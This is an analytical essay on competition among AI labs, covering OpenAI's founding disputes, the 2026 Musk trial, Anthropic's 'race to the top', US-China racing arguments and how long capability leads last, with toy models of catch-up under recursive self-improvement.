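In February 2016 Sutskever thought that AI lacked key ideas and that big computer clusters mattered less than good people. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of chips, and he told Musk that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, and he wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000.

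Technical evidence led Sutskever to this view, but some of that evidence came from Google's results. A rival can push a lab to buy chips by threatening it and by showing it what chips can do. Sutskever also had the threat in mind, since he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than OpenAI could pay. The founders agreed that they had to keep up with Google, but not on how:

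- In 2017 Musk negotiated for a majority stake in a new for-profit company, with control of it at first. The talks collapsed that September after Sutskever and Brockman objected that he could end up with absolute control over AGI. They also admitted that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions.
- In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, argued that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete with Google and should attach itself to Tesla. Musk, who ran Tesla, agreed that this was the only path.
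- Brockman told Musk the same day that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI, with its own chips and data centres. He wanted to try to keep it a non-profit.
- In March 2019 Altman set up a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The draft announcement said that OpenAI had to grow faster than planned because spending on compute was rising exponentially across the field.

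Most of these plans suited the people who proposed them. If fear of Google could support all of them, it does not explain why OpenAI ended up with one rather than another. The same fear also supported opposite views on openness among the founders. In 2016 Musk said they had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI out of any one company's hands, which was an argument for sharing it. In 2018 Karpathy warned that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by doing its research openly.

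OpenAI's choice to race is clearest in the argument about money. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was relaying messages between the founders, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Either sum would have paid for a serious research lab, but not for one that could match Google. In 2022 Altman told Musk that he had seen "no alternative" to changing OpenAI's structure, but this was true only if OpenAI had to stay at the front. Its 2018 charter had made that assumption, on the grounds that advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough.

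Still, the founders seem to have believed in the race rather than invented a rival as a pretext. In their emails, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, though it left the details to be agreed case by case. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the founders chose to join the race and then drew conclusions from it that were too convenient.

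### Hao's account of OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for an article that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she found a gap between what the company said in public and how it worked in private. In her account, fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had worn away the founders' ideals of openness and collaboration. Current and former staff described a company preoccupied with secrecy, its public image and the loyalty of its employees. Many insisted on anonymity, so outsiders cannot easily check their claims.

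Hao was writing almost three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had already delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 but had not yet withheld the methods behind GPT-4. David Manheim, in *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History*, argues that OpenAI was effectively alone in large language models through 2021. If he is right, the company became secretive and competitive before it had a close rival in the technology that made it famous. Its founders had feared Google for years, but the company was reacting at least partly to what Google might do, which gives its leaders' beliefs a larger role than the structural view allows.

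Hao extended the argument in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Her thesis, as Deck (2025) describes it in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, is that OpenAI seeks not only scale or market share but global power comparable to that of the colonial empires. If so, defeating its rivals would not satisfy the company, and having fewer of them would not make it much more restrained. Hao also rejects the idea that the present course is inevitable, a position summed up in the title of her interview with Cadwalladr (2026), *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*.

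### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by turning OpenAI towards profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk did not really care about OpenAI's non-profit status and wanted to win the AI race against Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The accusation was awkward because OpenAI had justified seeking investors by saying it needed to keep up with the field's spending on compute.

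Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). Altman testified that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

According to Lopatto (2026), Brockman said that when Musk left OpenAI, Musk told him he would start a competing AGI project inside Tesla because the world needed a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Musk would keep it secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". The secrecy would have hidden a project from Tesla's shareholders rather than methods from its competitors. However, Brockman was a defendant, and portraying Musk as a rival helped his side.

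The trial also made public text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed trying to buy OpenAI together, as Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

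The jury therefore never decided whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained. OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure should come next, and that talks ended because the others refused to give him full control. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

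The verdict also left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a Texas jury will hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

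### How talk of a race closes off debate

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that if AGI is expected to solve every problem eventually, almost any expense or harm involved in building it seems justified in public debate. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who set aside the climate damage from data centres because he thought AI had a better chance of solving climate change than people did. Anyone who objects to a data centre on climate grounds then has to argue against a promised solution to climate change.

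The belief that another company would build AGI anyway strengthens the effect. It makes regulation look pointless and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm that existing systems do. It also helps companies raise money for chips and data centres, which favours the firms that already control them. The AI Now Institute thinks warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect, because they too portray the technology as all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China.

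It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. Fear that Japan would dominate AI helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on a programme that failed by its own standards.

Part of the case is out of date. The institute relied on an early 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But the main argument does not depend on AGI being far away. Even if it were a year off, people could still disagree about who should build it and under what rules. A bigger weakness is that a claim can be true even if it is useful to a company.

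In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could help bring one about, because people who believe they are in a race have more reason to cut corners and less reason to cooperate. They were writing mainly about countries, but the OpenAI emails show how the same thing could happen between labs. In February 2016 Musk advised his co-founders that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". If every lab followed that advice, each would act as though the race were closer than it was, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes a leader less careful.

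### Two charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them. If labs use the race as an excuse, their calls for regulation may also serve their own interests. Critics on opposing political sides have accused Anthropic of this.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf responds to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and he argues that the leading company should not decide how the industry is regulated. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise any that got in its way.

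One proposal was to place outside evaluators inside each lab, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because governments require it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earned a fifth as much as their colleagues would eventually apply to work there. If they earned the same as the staff, the money would come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

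In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks and Karpf agree that Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic, but Sacks wanted fewer rules, while Karpf wants the government to impose and enforce tougher ones.

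It is hard to tell from the rules Anthropic asks for whether it is using the race as an excuse. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic less than a rival that does none. But a careful lab that sincerely wanted others to be careful would ask for the same thing. Support for a rule that would cost Anthropic more than it cost its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

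The emails show an early case of a founder timing a call for regulation to suit his plans. In June 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk delay a letter on regulation until their new lab was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone building AI himself. He had also promised that the lab would support all regulation, so the delay shows an interest in presentation more than hostility to rules.

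### Whether the founders explain the followers

OpenAI's early decisions can explain how its race with Google began, but they do not obviously explain why companies founded years later behave in similar ways. If a new lab with different leaders also makes large claims, guards its methods and buys as many chips as it can, competitive pressure seems a better explanation than the character of a few people in 2015.

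The critics can reply that many leaders of the later labs came from OpenAI. Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. Musk and Sutskever were among OpenAI's co-founders, and Musk later started xAI while Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. They brought the beliefs that AGI was coming and that it mattered a great deal who built it. The four labs are therefore not independent examples of what competition does to a lab.

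These departures also suggest how beliefs could bring more labs into a race. Altman argued in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first. Anyone who distrusts an existing lab can make the same argument for founding another, and each new lab gives the others another rival to worry about.

But shared founders cannot explain the whole industry. DeepMind is older than OpenAI, Meta's AI lab grew out of an established company, and DeepSeek's founder came from a Chinese hedge fund. Google and Meta also spend enormous sums on compute and keep their best models closed, which suggests that competition, or the ordinary commercial value of AI, matters as well.

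Neither explanation fully fits DeepSeek and Mistral. Both compete with the American labs, yet they let people download their strongest models. They may do this because they hold different beliefs about openness, as the critics would expect. But labs that are behind also have a commercial reason to give their models away, since doing so can win users from the leaders.

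## The view that labs have good reasons apart from rivalry

Defenders of the labs think a lab with no competitors could have the same reasons to buy compute, keep some results secret and make dramatic statements. They also say a careful lab must be at the frontier to influence the rest of the industry. This second argument applies only if there are other labs to influence, so it is a reason to take part in a race rather than a reason to think there isn't one.

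### Scaling because it works

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws. He says that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend lasts another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a huge number of AI systems smarter than Nobel prizewinners. If he is right, even a lab with no rivals would want more compute. But he is also assuming that lower error, which is all that scaling laws predict, will keep producing useful abilities.

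This explains why a lab would scale, but not why it would hurry. A lab with no rivals could wait for cheaper chips and train the same model for less money. To explain the hurry without rivalry, defenders need a reason to want the benefits of AI soon. Amodei (2026) gives a personal reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

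The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the point more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who gives priority to people alive today should care about even a small change in the arrival date of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom adds that the date matters much less to someone who gives equal weight to future generations, because that person's first priority is avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

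Altman's goal of universal prosperity is also a reason to build quickly, with or without rivals. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the principles as a rationale for OpenAI's more unusual business decisions. It points out that Altman considers a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people share it, but not one with many competing providers. If other companies can also supply cheap AI, the goal of prosperity does not explain why OpenAI has to buy so much of the compute itself.

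### Withholding results that could help attackers

OpenAI was still publishing most of its research when it predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI did not explain the concerns in the charter, but an obvious one is that criminals or hostile governments could use what a lab publishes.

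The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it is unclear how much weight it carries. The newer principles that Altman published in April 2026 omit the charter's prediction about publishing and its promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. OpenAI had suggested that a typical trigger for that help would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If Amodei's forecast is right, several labs may now meet that test at once, which the charter did not provide for. The nearest equivalent in Altman's principles is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

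OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times over nine years of tax filings and eventually removed every reference to safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal, and it still mentions safety when it describes the mission online.

OpenAI's best-known early attempt to hold back a model involved GPT-2, whose weights it was nervous about releasing. Altman now calls that nervousness "a misplaced worry", although he credits the episode with teaching OpenAI to release models step by step so that society could adapt. The episode shows that a lab can withhold a model for safety reasons and be wrong about the danger, but GPT-2 was so weak that the mistake is poor evidence about much stronger models.

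Bostrom also discusses misuse and thinks it would be a bad idea to publish the code for autonomous weapons, for example. But most basic AI research produces techniques that people can use for almost anything, and a lab can't hide these from attackers without also hiding them from everyone else, including its competitors. This makes it hard to tell a lab's safety reasons for secrecy from its commercial ones.

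His main worry, however, is that openness makes the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mostly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a lab needs six months to make a finished AI system safe. A lab with a year's lead can do this and still be first, but a lab with a month's lead cannot. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

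Bostrom reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness:

| What a lab shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and source code | AI spreads faster, and a small group is less likely to monopolise it | Rivals catch up, so the leader has less room to pause | Good in the near term, but may add to the risk in the final stages |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can help and can correct the lab's optimism | Other secrets may leak out with them | Good, if little else leaks |
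| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | The race may become more intense | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the lab and cooperate | None given | Generally good |

A lab with no possible competitors could publish its methods and still pause whenever it liked. Bostrom's main argument for secrecy therefore depends on rivalry, even though its purpose is safety. Only the argument about attackers would apply equally to a lab without rivals.

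He also considers a plan much like the one in OpenAI's charter, in which a lab publishes freely until AI becomes dangerous. Early findings would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them does little harm. But a lab that can close whenever it wants has not really committed to sharing the benefits of AI, and its rivals have less reason to trust it.

Bostrom's distinctions suggest judging a lab's motives more by what kind of information it withholds than by how much. A lab that keeps secrets for safety should still share its safety methods and plans, whereas one protecting a commercial lead has less reason to.

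### Warnings that come before the proof

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023," he wrote, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he speaks this way because Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to his country of geniuses. If lab leaders wait until everyone can see the danger, he argues, governments will have too little time to respond. He considers it his duty to be open about the risks and rejects the popular industry view that AI needs "better marketing". He says he has warned about job losses so that governments and companies can prepare, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom".

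There is some evidence that Amodei means what he says about the risks of AI. By his own account, he was working on them in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. But Quartz wrote that the January essay also read as "a positioning statement", and counted 12 uses of the phrase about a country of geniuses. Amodei could believe his warning and still benefit from it, because saying that AI could overwhelm society's institutions also advertises how powerful it is.

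Sincerity does not fully answer the charge of hype. Amodei's argument depends on claims that outsiders cannot yet check, because a warning has to come before there is proof. A record of accurate forecasts would be a better defence than good intentions.

A lab leader with no rivals would have the same duty to warn. But competition may affect which sincere people run labs. If investors and recruits prefer founders who think AGI is close, people who think it is far away will find it harder to build a leading lab. The leaders could then all be honest, and competition would still partly explain why they all think AGI is close.

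### The race to the top

Amodei's reason for building AI despite fearing it is what he calls the race to the top, in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then leads its rivals to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic can also publish safety techniques for other labs to use, and detailed risk analyses that help the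 public judge the industry.

If this works, rivalry can spread precautions as well as discourage them. But it helps only with precautions that recruits, customers or journalists notice and value, so a lab would gain little from a slow and expensive one that nobody outside the lab can see.

Amodei doesn't identify X or the companies that copied it, so his account of recruitment is hard to check. A later case is easier to follow. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators, and in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give them the same sort of access as employees. OpenAI then made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, says neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Competition seems to have helped the promise spread, then limited how fully the labs kept it.

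Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, a careful lab that speeds up and cuts the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. The careful lab would have to persuade the leader to adopt very effective precautions to make up for that. If it pulled far ahead of everyone, it could be completely safe and still win, but its rivals would probably speed up too.

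Amodei also says, in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz treats this as a serious problem for Anthropic's strategy. He argues that Anthropic encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence when it could set an example from second place. He also thinks even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are far too low.

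The case for being first depends on how much extra influence a lab gains from it, compared with how much the lab speeds up everyone else. Amodei doesn't estimate either. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Giving up part of a lead is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

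OpenAI likewise assumed in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Two labs cannot both lead, so if every lab that considers itself careful thinks it must lead in order to make the others careful, those labs will race one another.

Another reason to be at the frontier doesn't depend on influencing rivals. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and the models may also help with the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* uses this argument to explain why Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. He writes that studying the risks with 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models offer plenty to learn from. A lab with no competitors would need capable models for the same reason. But researchers only need access to such models, and an existing lab could give outsiders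 that access without anyone starting another frontier lab.

### Democracies and authoritarian states

Some lab leaders make a similar argument about countries. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

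In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

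Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American labs' algorithms. He thought a dictator with superintelligence could then use robot police and mass surveillance to stay in power permanently. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it could gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He wanted democracies to build a lead of about two years and offer China a deal once it was clear they would win.

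Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner had money at stake, since he was raising an investment fund based on these ideas. Kannegieter also warned that leaders who believed such a contest was existential and only a few years away could justify almost anything. Later models have made much of Kannegieter's technical case against AGI by 2027 outdated, but the warning still applies. Labs have already used the contest to argue against rules they dislike. *Against Racing to AGI* cites OpenAI's claim that some regulations, including ones on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China.

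Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, offer a more searching criticism because they accept the main assumptions behind such a race. Suppose superintelligence really would let one country defeat every other. They argue that racing to build it would then be extremely dangerous for the country that tried, for three reasons:

- China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals thought they could win. In the last case, the United States might lose.
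- A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it if anyone lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control is most likely.
- Whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

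These dangers change the game the two countries are playing. *Against Racing to AGI* describes how supporters of racing see that game. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Only the order of the scores matters, and it makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If Katzke and Futerman are right, winning the race is worse than a world in which nobody races, so racing alone scores 3 and neither country racing scores 4. The game is then a stag hunt, and a country should race only if it expects the other to do so.

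They believe that inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That now looks optimistic, because labs sell their most advanced models to ordinary customers and also use them to build the next ones. Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing a forbidden project from normal business.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They could be wrong, since outsiders can easily misread a government's intentions, and Aschenbrenner expected China to make an enormous effort once it understood the stakes. But if they are right, an American sprint to beat China could help push it into racing.

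Even if democracies must stay ahead of China, American labs don't necessarily have to race one another. Amodei himself wants labs in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination may be legally difficult. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to improve safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. By his reasoning, a larger lead over China gives American labs less excuse to hurry.

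## Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

Nearly every argument for racing assumes that whoever builds AGI first will keep a large benefit. The model by Armstrong and colleagues ends when one team wins, and Aschenbrenner expected a short lead in superintelligence to decide a war. No lab has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so nobody can check these claims directly. But AI companies have been overtaking one another for years, which gives some idea of how long a lead lasts.

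### How long leads on tests have lasted

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands another 17 times, and the median model had led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

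These figures exaggerate how often companies overtake one another, because a lab sometimes replaces its own best model. Globaia, which follows the same index over a slightly different period, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one lab to another since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Some leads were also very small. Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026 with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani.

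Followers have stayed close as well. Since January 2026, the best open-weights models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Yet Epoch AI found that every model at the front of the index over those years came from the United States. Chinese labs have repeatedly reached the American labs' level, but only some months later. The lead has moved quickly from lab to lab, always within a small group of American companies. So far, belonging to that group has mattered more than being first within it. The group's advantage may also come more from money, chips and American export controls than from an early start.

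The index can also miss a lead that a lab keeps secret, because it depends on test results for models that outsiders know about.

### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier job than the leader because it doesn't have to find out for itself which ideas work. It can read about them, hire people who already know them or study the finished product. The researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, for example, did not have to rediscover what they had learned there. Even a lab that publishes nothing about its methods shows its rivals, by releasing a model, that the result is possible and worth spending money on.

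Followers can also use distillation, in which a company sends a strong model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company needs only a customer account, not the strong model's weights or the methods used to produce them.

Anthropic disclosed that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, out of about $33 billion. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, but the figure covers every kind of violation, so the share that came from distillation is unknown. If the experts are right, some competitors have been paying Anthropic large sums for help in catching up with it.

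Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because the copied answers are only as good as the model that produced them. The record of the Chinese labs fits this, although a shortage of advanced chips could also explain why they have not overtaken the leading labs.

A follower that stole a model's weights would close the whole gap at once. Anthropic warns investors that hackers working for a state, or people hired under false identities, could take its proprietary information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's lead in AI short-lived.

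Anthropic does not expect to keep its lead for long. In June 2026 it was offering its Mythos models to selected organisations, including power and water companies. It estimated that many other AI companies might have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic had just begun the process of selling shares to the public, so it had little commercial reason to understate its lead. But the estimate supported its argument that defenders needed early access to the models. The estimate also covered many companies, so the closest rival might need less time.

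### A lead in money is a different thing

A lab can earn more than its rivals without having the best model on general tests. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). No Anthropic model led Epoch's index that year, or at any other time between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

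The newspaper attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) points to the company's early focus on business customers. Both explanations suggest that Anthropic found a valuable part of the market and served it well, something that an average score across dozens of tests would not measure.

By June 2026 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. The Los Angeles Times says Anthropic has surpassed its older rival. Their revenue is harder to compare because OpenAI filed for its own listing confidentially and has put off going public, so it has not published accounts like Anthropic's.

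OpenAI's head start still gave it a large commercial advantage, which lasted much longer than its lead on tests. ChatGPT made it the best-known company in the field, and investors continued to see it as the leader for about two years after GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch's index. But a company founded six years after OpenAI still overtook it.

Anthropic's position is no more secure. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of its Opus models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that summer is a weak season. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But if Mowshowitz is right, a few disappointing models were enough for Anthropic to lose business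 within months.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This could mean that customers would leave if Anthropic stopped improving its models. Or customers may move to each new Claude when it appears, in which case the figure is weak evidence about their loyalty.

A lead in chips differs from other leads because the owner can rent the chips out. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, yet it has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power. Fried points out that either company can cancel the arrangement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could withdraw much of the computing power that now helps its rival's models.

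### A market with no final winner

These facts fit the view that AI is an ordinary market, in which several companies sell similar products, prices fall, customers switch, and each seller has to keep improving. Some companies earn far more than others, but none wins the competition permanently.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to Yeni Şafak. The newspaper also reports, citing the investment researcher Morningstar, that prices for processing text with AI have fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic made Claude Opus 20% cheaper in September. The Chinese lab Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. As followers' models get closer to the leader's, the leader can charge less of a premium.

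Customers can switch quickly, at least in parts of the market. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of the text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, so developers were using cheap models for most of their work and paying a high price for the best ones. Developers probably switch more easily than banks or hospitals, so these figures may overstate how easily customers switch in the market as a whole.

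Anthropic's customers could leave easily, since many of them pay by usage and have no multi-year commitment. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Fried. Those companies' spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter, so most of the potential market is still open to latecomers. But these customers also have little reason to look for a cheaper supplier, because halving such a small bill would barely change their costs. An early entrant could therefore keep many of them for a while simply because staying is convenient.

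Even if a lead doesn't last, labs still have reasons to hurry. A lead of a few months is worth billions of dollars in sales, and when it disappears, labs can compete for the next one. This is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's profits at each moment depend on how far ahead it is, than to a race with one prize at the end. Ordinary competition can explain why a lab buys chips and guards its methods, even if the lab doesn't believe in AGI.

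But it gives a lab much less reason to accept a serious risk of disaster. A company that falls behind in an ordinary market loses money and can try again. Anthropic went about two years without leading Epoch's index and ended that period with a higher valuation than OpenAI. Leaders who think losing once means losing for good must believe that some future lead will differ from earlier ones.

### Why the next lead might last

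People who believe that being first brings a lasting advantage usually cite recursive self-improvement. A lab whose AI speeds up its research would get a better AI sooner, which would speed up its research further. Rendall and colleagues describe how such a cycle could involve better algorithms, better chips and the ability to manufacture more chips. The lab that started first would then pull away from the others.

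An example with invented numbers makes the argument easier to judge. An "ordinary month" is the progress a lab makes in one month with human researchers. The leader has just built an AI that can do research, and the follower is three ordinary months behind. In the next quarter, each lab makes three ordinary months of progress. After that, the leader's pace doubles every quarter as its AI improves, so it makes 6, then 12, then 24 ordinary months of progress. The follower goes through the same stages one quarter later.

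After a year the leader has made 45 ordinary months of progress, and the follower is 24 ordinary months behind. The follower will reach the leader's present level in one more quarter, so on the calendar it is still only three months behind. Because progress compounds, a three-month lead is now worth as much as a two-year lead used to be.

Now suppose the follower can also copy the leader. At the end of each quarter it closes part of the remaining gap, and whatever it has copied speeds up its own research from then on. The table shows the gap in ordinary months.

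| | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress compounds, no copying | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Progress compounds, follower copies a quarter of the gap | 3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Progress compounds, follower copies half of the gap | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Progress is steady, follower copies half of the gap | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

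When progress is steady, any regular copying shrinks the lead. If progress compounds so fast that the gap would double each quarter without copying, the follower has to close half of the gap every quarter just to stop it growing. A follower that could close 75% of the gap each quarter would be almost level with the leader within a year. Recursive self-improvement therefore does not guarantee a growing lead, and much depends on whether copying speeds up as well.

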